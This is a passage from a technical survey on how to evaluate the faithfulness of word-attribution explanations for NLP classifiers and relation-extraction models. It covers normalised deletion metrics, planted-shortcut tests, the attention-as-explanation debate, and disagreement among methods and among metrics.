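| B | 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.7 if a or b is present, plus 0.3 if c or d is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.7 if a and b are both present, plus 0.3 if c and d both are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Removing model A's inputs in the correct order (d, b, a, c) lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. A perfect explanation for model B scores 0.90, because one input accounts for most of the output and the drop from removing it counts in every step. The two explanations are equally faithful. Model C resembles the sentence with both "CEO" and "president", where removing one title has no effect. Its best possible explanation scores 0.60, less than the *worst* possible one for model D.

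Real models also differ in this way. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal on short Yelp reviews and found that the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They also found eleven published studies that compare such scores across models.

Their repair puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1:

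normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Perfect explanations of models A and B now both score 1. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for model A, 0.45 for model B and 1 for model C.

Finding the limits exactly means trying every order, which is only possible for very short texts. For longer ones, the team used beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B × N² runs of the model for a text of N words. A beam of 5 was enough on four of their five datasets, and a text of 100 tokens took about a minute with BERT on a fast graphics processor. An average TACRED sentence has 34 context words, so a beam of 5 would take about 5,800 runs. But AG-News, whose articles are about as long as TACRED sentences, needed a beam of 1,000. If relation models also needed a beam that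 large, each sentence would take over a million runs.

Normalisation changed the order of models much more than the order of explanation methods. Edin and colleagues measured the agreement between raw and normalised rankings with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order. For comprehensiveness, tau for the models ranged from 0.25 on AG-News to 0.93 on IMDB. For explanation methods within a single model, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

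A correction that takes less computation, which Zhao and Aletras take from Carton and colleagues, divides comprehensiveness by the fall in probability when the whole input is missing. In the example with "born" and "in", the fall with only the entities left is 0.80, so "born" scores 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This adjusts for the model's confidence and needs only one extra run, but it can't correct for how a model combines its evidence. All four of Edin and colleagues' formulas fall from 1 to 0 when everything is missing, so their scores would be divided by 1 and stay the same.

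Normalisation solves the problem it was designed for, but the upper and lower limits it uses also come from running the model on damaged texts. If a strange fragment sends the probability to zero, the search will find that fragment and set the upper limit by it, which could make a faithful explanation look poor. The formula can also make meaningless variation look like a large difference between explanations. If every possible deletion leaves the probability of *no_relation* between 0.95 and 0.97, the formula stretches that difference of 0.02 over the whole scale.

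### Which deletion results still hold

Deletion results are most reliable when they compare explanation methods on a single model, with the same way of removing words, the same number of words removed and a random baseline. Normalisation rarely changes the rankings in such comparisons. The strange inputs that deletion creates still can, as when LIME and Anchors switched order on SNLI. A small lead is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, unless it also appears with another way of removing words or on a model trained on texts with missing words.

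Atanasova and colleagues' BERT results on short texts meet most of these conditions. Their best gradient method clearly beat random masking on both e-SNLI and the tweets, which is good evidence that it found words those models needed. Beham's finding that LIME beats random words for AGGCN holds for the same reason. But LIME's nearly equal comprehensiveness for AGGCN and Naive Bayes doesn't mean it explains the two models equally well. Raw scores also can't show that a new training method makes a model easier to explain, because the training may have changed how many words the model uses or how it reacts to missing ones.

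For a single prediction, a researcher can compare the effect of deleting the marked words with the effect of deleting many random sets of the same size. If removing "born" lowers the probability more than removing almost any other word, the model is probably sensitive to it. A smaller drop is less informative, because another word may supply the same evidence.

Some tests avoid deletion. For example, *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) checks whether an explanation marks matching words in a sentence and its translation. In relation extraction, researchers can also check a deletion result on ordinary sentences by rewriting the context, as Klöser and colleagues did.

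## Tests in which the right explanation is planted in advance

In these tests, researchers arrange the data or the model so that they know the reason for a prediction beforehand, then check whether an explanation method finds it. They don't know the model's real reasons when they compare an explanation with human rationales, which reflect people's judgement, or when they delete words, which shows how the model behaves on damaged text. Sarpong and Commey point out that planting the reason gives controlled knowledge of what a model relies on, which human rationales cannot supply. How sure researchers can be of that knowledge depends on the test's design.

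### Documents joined from different classes

The loosest design uses unaltered training data. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained networks to classify Yelp reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts by topic. They split the test texts into sentences, shuffled them, and joined ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network assigns a hybrid to Middle East politics, the reason should lie in a sentence from a post on that topic. An explanation method gets a hit if the word it scores highest is in such a sentence.

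The table gives the range of hit rates across five kinds of network, all older than transformers. LIMSSE, the team's own variant of LIME, runs the model on stretches of one to six consecutive words instead of texts with words removed at random.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 |
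| Gradient times input | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Gradient length | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |

Random choice does well on Yelp because the dataset has only two labels, so most words come from a review with the predicted label. Gradient length does no better than random choice on Yelp. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a sign, which means it can't distinguish evidence for the predicted class from the large amount of evidence for other classes in a hybrid document.

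The weakness of the design is that nobody checks which sentence the network used. The team discarded hybrids whose predicted topic matched none of their sentences (14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids), but a positive review can still contain a negative sentence. But explanations can also get credit for identifying reasons that people miss. For example, the surname Kolstad appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network has probably learned it as a sign of that topic. One explanation marked the name in an electronics post where the human annotator had not.

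A second experiment used unmodified sentences from Wikipedia. Networks read everything before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. An explanation method succeeded if it gave the subject the highest score. Layer-wise relevance propagation found the subject in 86% to 91% of correct predictions. LIMSSE, which did best on hybrid documents, found it in 62% to 67%, about the same as always choosing the last word before the verb. LIMSSE relies on short stretches of text, which can't connect a verb to a distant subject. It would have the same trouble with a TACRED sentence in which the two entities are 20 words apart.

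### Marker words that fix the label

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted the reason in the training data. They took texts from three datasets (SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity), inserted invented words at random positions, and set the label according to those words, whatever the text said. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

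- A single marker decides the label.
- A marker decides the label only if a second, fixed word is also present.
- Two markers are present, and their order decides the label.

For the two-word shortcuts, the team also inserted only one of the words into some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that one word would not be enough to predict the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, BERT and an LSTM were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were right half of the time, so nothing else in those texts can have predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

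The main score is precision, the share of the top k words that are planted, where k is the number of planted words. A second score is the rank of the lowest-ranked planted word. If the two planted words come first and fifteenth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 15. The table gives precision on SST-2, whose texts average 20 tokens.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
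|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

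Gradient length did very badly on hybrid documents but is nearly perfect on BERT here. One reason is that a marked text contains little that competes with the marker, so it matters less that gradient length has no sign. The network also matters, since on the LSTM the same method usually finds only one of two planted words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each vector past a layer unchanged.

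Gradient times input shows the opposite pattern, and on BERT integrated gradients with a zero baseline matches it exactly in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This is probably because BERT rescales every embedding to a standard size before using it, so shrinking the embeddings towards zero changes almost nothing until the very end of the path, leaving little for the method to measure. Using the mask token as the baseline raised precision for a single marker from 0.29 to 0.71. Chen and colleagues used the zero baseline on their DocRED relation extraction models, which are also built on BERT-type networks, so their finding that names and full stops scored highest looks less secure.

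The type of shortcut also changes how the methods rank. On IMDB, gradient times input always found a single marker in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut depended on two words. LIME's precision on BERT for the two-word shortcut was 0.77, but finding both words meant going an average of 97 places down its list, so a developer who read only the top would often see just one of them.

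The check is weaker for the two-word shortcuts than for single markers. Every text in the marked test sets contains both words, so a model that used only one of them in the word-in-context rule could also score 100%. In that case, an explanation with a precision of 0.5 would be correct. The ordinary examples with one word discourage the model from relying on a single word, but a test on new texts with only one of the words would show whether it does. The results also come from one training run per setting.

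In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more natural cue, actors' names in film reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. To check that GPT-2 had learned the link, they swapped names in the test reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "negative" one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" one. Even a name planted in 0.1% of reviews, and paired with the "wrong" sentiment a fifth of the time, lowered accuracy by 4 points.

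They then took 1,000 positive reviews, inserted either the "negative" actor or a neutral name, and tested whether each method's scores distinguished the two. LIME and a new method, head-based token attribution, did this better than integrated gradients. The new method adds up what selected attention heads pass from each token towards the label. It separated the two sets more widely than LIME and needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME used 3,000. However, the team designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same planted names, and they acknowledge that it may not work for other shortcuts.

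### Labels that only the inserted words can predict

A model can get the right answer without using a planted feature if the rest of the input already gives that answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier image test, which assumed that a network told dogs from birds by the background. The network could also have used only the animals themselves.

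The researchers relabel the whole dataset. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. No model's expected accuracy can then exceed max(r, 1 − r) using only the original features. At r = 0.5 the original text doesn't help predict the label, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from whatever the researchers insert afterwards.

They applied this to 12,000 beer reviews. After assigning labels at random, they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy on 1,000 test reviews, which would be practically impossible by luck. The score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the articles:

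share = Σ over articles of |score| / Σ over all words of |score|

The articles' share of the attention weight should be close to 100%. It was 8.6%, and articles make up 7.9% of the words. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3%. Each position in this network also holds information from neighbouring words, so the model may have got its information about the articles from the positions beside them. But someone reading the heat-map couldn't tell that the model used articles.

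In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. In the other half, the articles were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, the uninformative articles received the remaining 12.6%, and other words received 75.4%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one part selects words and another classifies from those words alone. When all articles were informative, all but one of these models selected them almost perfectly, and the exception tended to pick the first few words. In the harder version, the models selected some uninformative articles and missed informative ones, especially when the team trained the selector by reinforcement learning. So a rationale can contain words that the classifier ignores, even when the classifier sees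 nothing else.

The same paper explains how a planted test can reject a correct explanation. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. If a network predicts *negative* because the top is empty, an explanation that marks the top is right, even though the watermark is at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a feature could have appeared. In their image experiments, several methods found a watermark more easily than its absence. TACRED's *no_relation* label raises the same problem, but a sentence has no fixed place where the missing word would have been.

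### Models that follow known rules

Researchers can know the complete rule behind an artificial language. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to recognise strings whose first two symbols match, such as "aabcb", and to reject near misses such as "cabcb". The networks reached 100% accuracy on training and test data, which is possible only by comparing the first two symbols.

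One test compared methods that score pairs of symbols rather than single symbols. Each method was scored by how highly it ranked the correct pair, where 1 means the pair always came first and about 0.5 is chance. Whether a method found the rule depended on what replaced the original symbols. Removing both symbols and measuring the change scored 0.49 when the replacements were zero vectors, 1.00 when they came from other valid strings, and 0.53 when they came from invalid strings. Another method, Archipelago, scored 0.24 with replacements from valid strings and 1.00 with replacements from invalid ones.

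Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of networks by hand, which removed the remaining doubt about what a network has learned. One task is to decide whether a string contains an "a" somewhere before a "b", or one of three similar pairs. In "aacb", both "a"s and the "b" matter and the "c" does not. Hao built two networks that give the same answer for every string. One counts the symbols and pairs it has read, and the other simulates a simple automaton.

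The explanations differed greatly. For "aacb" in the counting network, integrated gradients marked the three relevant symbols. Leave-one-out assigned no importance to either "a", because removing one leaves the other, which is enough. In the automaton network, three of the five methods marked only the last symbol.

Hao also ran a deletion test, repeatedly removing the highest-scoring symbol until no relevant pair was left. Any shortened string is still a valid input for these networks, so the test avoids the usual problem of deletion producing unnatural text. The table gives the percentage of the string removed, where lower is better.

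| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The best method on one network is close to random on the other. The networks give identical answers, so no one could have predicted this from them. Nobody knows which kind of computation a trained relation model performs.

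Hao concludes that people should view heat-maps with scepticism. But some of the "errors" have a reasonable interpretation. In the counting network, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned no relevance to the first symbol of each pair, and the second symbol is the one that raises the count of pairs. In the automaton network, replacing a symbol with zeros resets the memory, and the leave-one-out scores correctly reflect that. Even when every weight is known, which symbols mattered can depend on whether the question is about the rule or about how the network carries it out.

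### Data with nothing to find

A researcher can also test explanation methods on data in which nothing predicts the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each, and confirmed that neither did better than chance. Since no position matters more than another, over many sequences a method should give its highest score to each position about equally often.

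The bias scores are Jensen-Shannon distances between a method's choices and an even spread, ranging from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A method that always chose the first of 20 positions would score about 0.92. On BERT, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.39 to 0.53 across three artificial datasets, against 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME and 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. ModernBERT generally had less position bias than BERT but more lexical bias, meaning a preference for particular tokens. With plain gradients on sequences of 18 different punctuation marks and similar symbols, ModernBERT's position bias was only 0.05, but its lexical bias was 0.56.

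Not all of this bias can be attributed to the explanation methods. A network trained on random labels still produces outputs, and these may depend on the first token by accident, in which case marking that token would be faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their distance from an even spread combines the model's bias with the method's, so they also compared methods on the same models. Plain gradients usually differed most from the other methods in the positions they marked, which suggests that the method contributes to the bias, although a majority of methods can also be wrong together. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method and did not reveal the bias.

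The team's second experiment used texts made of three real sentences. Either all three stated a causal relation or none did, and every set of three appeared in all six orders. Both models classified the texts almost perfectly, with F1 above 0.98. If order made no difference, the highest-scoring word would fall in each sentence position a third of the time. Explanations of BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, especially when the text stated no causal relation. For ModernBERT's positive predictions, the bias was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with a version of SHAP. The model and texts were the same, so the difference must come from the methods.

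### How to plant a marker in TACRED-style sentences

None of these studies planted an explanation in relation extraction data. The design below is a hypothetical example with invented numbers.

One test plants invented words in entity-masked sentences about a person and a city. These entity types fit both *per:city_of_birth* and *per:city_of_death*, so they don't determine which label is correct. The evaluator makes two copies of a sentence such as "SUBJ-PER gave a speech in OBJ-CITY on Monday", then inserts "zorp" into one and labels it as a birth, and inserts "blick" into the other and labels it as a death. The copies are otherwise identical, so only the invented word can determine the label. The evaluator also inserts a third invented word, "wump", into some ordinary sentences without changing their labels, so that an odd word is not a signal in itself. The evaluator then trains the model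 on these sentences together with the normal data.

The first check, following Bastings and colleagues, is that the model labels new marked sentences almost perfectly and keeps its usual F1 on ordinary ones. A model trained without the markers should be right half the time on the marked sentences if it has to choose between birth and death. Replacing "zorp" with "blick" should also change the prediction from birth to death.

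A stricter check uses sentences in which the marker contradicts the true label. *UNMASK* (2026) tests for suspected shortcuts this way, by checking whether a classifier predicts the associated label more often when the cue is present but wrong than when it is absent. The researcher could add "zorp" to 200 sentences such as "SUBJ-PER died in OBJ-CITY" and leave another 200 unchanged. If the model predicts a birth for 150 of the first group and 10 of the second, the difference is about 14 standard errors, and the model clearly uses the marker even when the rest of the sentence contradicts it.

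An explanation passes if "zorp" has the highest score among the context words. With 35 context words, a random ranking would pass about 3% of the time. The ranking leaves out the entities to keep the test fair to methods that can't score them. For methods that can, the researcher should record the entities' scores too, because the entities in this design don't help to distinguish a birth from a death.

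The design can also imitate cases where a sentence has the right words but the wrong entities, by making "zorp" indicate a birth only when it directly follows the subject. A heatmap that marks "zorp" would then be correct but incomplete.

Shahbazi and colleagues have already built most of what is needed to test explanations for bags of sentences. They made each distractor by taking a sentence from a bag without the relation in question and replacing its entities with the pair from the target bag. A researcher could check whether an explanation method scores these distractors below the bag's real evidence.

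### Whether results on planted reasons carry over

An invented word that determines the label, such as "zorp", is much simpler than most of the reasons a relation model learns by itself. A method that finds "zorp" may fail when the evidence is spread over "moved", "with her family" and "as a child". Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem, and their own results illustrate it. On a language of nested brackets, the method that removes pairs of symbols scored 0.68 when it replaced them with zero vectors and 0.94 when it replaced them with symbols from the training data. They then applied the method to a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and tested whether it found the grammatical links between words. This time it scored 0.70 with zero vectors and 0.49, about chance, with sampled words. This does not prove that the earlier result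 failed to carry over, because nobody knows how much RoBERTa uses those links.

Planted words may also be too easy to find because they are new. A method that tends to score rare or unusual tokens highly would pass the test without detecting what the model relies on. Uninformative decoys, such as "wump" or Zhou and colleagues' random articles, can expose such a method.

These objections weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. If a method can't find the one word that determines BERT's prediction in a 20-word review, there is little reason to trust it on a TACRED sentence where the evidence is less obvious. But the failure applies only to the tested combination of method, settings and network. For example, gradient length missed half of the two-word shortcuts in an LSTM but found nearly all of them in BERT.

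Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which researchers train a model that is certain to use a known feature and try the planned method on it before explaining the real model. The feature should resemble the suspected fault. To test whether a relation extraction model bases its predictions on entity names, for example, researchers should plant an invented company name that always appears with one relation, because a method that finds a nonsense word such as "zorp" planted in the context may still miss a name.

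## Why methods and metrics disagree about faithfulness

On BERT, gradient length found almost every marker word that Bastings and colleagues planted, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline missed most of the single markers. They could tell which method was right because they had planted the words. For an ordinary prediction, nobody knows which words the model relied on, so researchers have often judged explanation methods by whether the methods agree with one another. The best-known argument based on such agreement is about attention weights.

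### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTM networks with a single attention layer. This layer assigns a weight to the vector at each position, and the network classifies the weighted sum of the vectors. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words much as gradients and leave-one-out do, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

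The rankings from attention and gradients matched poorly. Kendall's tau between them (0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means the same order) averaged about 0.39 on SST, a set of film review sentences, and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other much better. Attention agreed better with gradients in a simpler network that processes each word separately, with a tau of 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification datasets, probably because each vector in that network holds information about only one word.

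Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights but kept the rest of the network the same. In one negative film review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the network's output stayed at 0.01. For many texts, they could make the weights almost as different as possible while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In hospital notes of patients with diabetes, however, a few words determine the label, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

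Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the altered weights. A network computes its own attention, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the weights they substituted. They had also searched for new weights separately for each text, which makes such weights easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

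They also tested whether the networks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. F1 on the newsgroup posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so altering the weights on that dataset can't show much about attention. They then retrained the networks with new random seeds. The weights on hospital notes without diabetes varied widely between these ordinary training runs, so finding different weights for those notes is not very surprising.

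Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a whole adversarial network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention, by minimising

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how strongly the training rewards different weights. This worked. On the IMDB film reviews, the adversarial network's F1 was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. On three of the four datasets, pushing the weights further apart eventually made the predictions diverge too, and the per-text search had exaggerated how easily one can change them. On SST, the weights could change almost freely.

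Finally, they gave the weights from each network to a much simpler one that reads every word in isolation. The table gives its F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

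The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. They tend to fall on words that are good evidence for the label. This property is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a word can be good evidence even if the LSTM didn't use it. The adversarial weights were poor guides for the simple network on every dataset except Anemia. Yet on SST and IMDB, the network that produced them classified about as well as the original. Presumably the vectors it attended to carried information from elsewhere in the text. A heat-map of its attention would mislead a reader, who could not detect the problem from the network's accuracy.

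The adversarial network is weaker evidence against the *original* network's attention. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* points out that such arguments assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Hao's two hand-built networks are a counterexample, since they compute identical answers in different ways. If the original and adversarial networks also work differently, both heat-maps could be correct.

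Later studies found limits to the attack. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different weights on question answering and sentence-pair tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that adversarial weights changed predictions more when the original network had also learned to predict masked words. How far attention can be trusted seems to depend on the task and the training. The dispute also has little direct bearing on current relation models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that it mostly concerned LSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism, while a transformer has many, spread over several layers.

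### Low agreement among attribution methods

Jain and Wallace's weak correlations between attention and both gradients and leave-one-out count against attention only if those two methods are a reliable standard. Jain and Wallace said that neither is the ground truth. Other researchers still began to present higher agreement with such methods as evidence that their own version of attention was more faithful.

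In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether the explanation methods used as yardsticks agree with one another. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used 500 texts from each of five datasets and trained each model three times. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau on the two film-review datasets.

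| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

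On DistilBERT, most pairs of explanation methods barely agree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but a tau of 0.04 means they put only about 52% of word pairs in the same order. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree most, but this isn't evidence that either is right, because Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients. If one fails on a model, the other probably will too. Methods also disagree outside text. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

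Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating attention by its agreement with other explanation methods, because those methods don't agree with each other either. They also doubt that there is one ideal ranking of the words for a method to match. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, for example, nobody can say which should come first.

They also argue that a low correlation can exaggerate the disagreement. For one SST-2 sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", and a reader would have found the heat-maps similar, but the average tau was 0.01 because the methods ordered the unimportant words differently. This example weakens the case against agreement as much as it supports it, since a measure restricted to the top words might have shown that the methods agree on what matters.

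Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task, alongside other metrics, instead of relying on agreement between methods. The human check measures plausibility. They also planned to use artificial data with one correct ranking, which is a better way to tell which of two disagreeing methods has failed.

### How much disagreement comes from fixing k

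Researchers who compare only the top words must choose how many to include. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) measures how this choice affects agreement among six methods on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. Each word's score is the share of methods that put it in their top k, and agreement is the average score of all words that at least one method picked. Suppose two methods pick three words each and share two of them. The shared words score 1 and the other two score 0.5, so agreement is 0.75. Two methods with no word in common would still have an agreement of 0.5.

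Agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the text, partly because larger selections overlap more by chance. In a text of 21 words, two random selections of four words share fewer than one word on average, while two random selections of twelve share about seven. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) makes the same point about setting k too high, and adds that setting it too low leaves important words out of the comparison.

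Kamp and colleagues therefore let k vary. Their rule keeps a word if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and the sentence's average. This selected an average of 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while people had marked about four. For gradient times input, the rule raised agreement by 0.10 compared with k = 1, but by only 0.02 compared with k = 4. For integrated gradients, the gain was never more than 0.04, and neither method gained anything over values of k above 5. The choice of k explains some disagreement, mostly where k was too small, but it can't explain Neely and colleagues' low correlations, because those use complete rankings.

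In the relation phrase "CEO and president", the rule can keep both titles because "and" separates them. But in "passed away", the two words are adjacent, so the rule keeps only the higher-scoring one, even if the model's prediction depends on both.

### When two metrics give opposite verdicts

The faithfulness metrics that might decide between methods also disagree with each other, even in very simple cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relation model gives the correct relation a probability of 0.92 for "OBJ-PER is the CEO and president of SUBJ-ORG". The probability is 0.90 with "CEO" as the only context word, and 0.88 with only "CEO" removed, because "president" also proves the relation. The rationale {CEO} therefore has an excellent sufficiency of 0.02 but a poor comprehensiveness of 0.04.

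For the rationale {of}, the word alone gives a probability of 0.15, and removing it from the sentence gives 0.70, so its sufficiency is 0.77 and its comprehensiveness is 0.22. {CEO} scores much better on sufficiency, but {of} scores better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because "CEO" is enough for the prediction but the prediction does not depend on it.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define this kind of conflict in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations, each metric scores a different explanation as more faithful. They prove that every pair among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity is rank-non-equivalent.

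Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests whether attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input. For deletions, it is

infidelity = average over deletions of [ sum of the deleted words' scores − actual fall in the output ]²

so lower is better. The proof uses a small model with four inputs, whose output is 20 when all are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions of this output. Infidelity uses the four single removals, and the other two metrics use each attribution's two highest-scoring inputs as the rationale.

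| Scores of the four inputs | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Inputs 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Inputs 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Inputs 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two inputs, 1 and 2, produce an output of only 1 when the other two are missing, the worst sufficiency of the three pairs.

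### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices, which they write as

faithfulness of e = A over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω)

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines the altered inputs on which to run the model. The assessment ℓ turns each result into a score for the explanation, and the aggregation A combines these scores into one number. The assessment may use the model only through its outputs for the original and the altered input.

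Infidelity fits this form as follows. Each comparison ω is a change I drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and the altered input is x′ = x − I. The attribution φ predicts that the output will fall by φ · (x − x′), the sum of each score times the change in its input. The assessment is the squared error of that prediction, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

ℓ(ω) = −( f(x) − f(x′) − φ · (x − x′) )²

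The aggregation is the mean, and the result is infidelity with its sign reversed. The table adds three more of the eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues rewrite in this form. They leave out tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after a random change | Squared error of the predicted fall, negated | Mean |
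| Comprehensiveness | Text without the rationale | f(x) − f(x′) | Mean of one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | f(x′) − f(x) | Mean of one comparison |
| Faithfulness correlation | Text without a random set of n words | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the deleted words' scores | Correlation |

Even within one metric, the ranking of two methods can reverse depending on which deletions are used. Suppose that removing either job title alone lowers the probability by 0.04, and removing both lowers it by 0.86. Leave-one-out gives each title a score of 0.04, while Shapley values divide the joint effect and give each 0.43. If infidelity is measured only on single deletions, leave-one-out has an error of zero and Shapley values have an error of 0.39² ≈ 0.15. If it is measured only on the deletion of both titles, Shapley values have an error of zero and leave-one-out has an error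 of 0.78² ≈ 0.61. A paper that reports infidelity without specifying the deletions omits a choice that can determine which method scores better.

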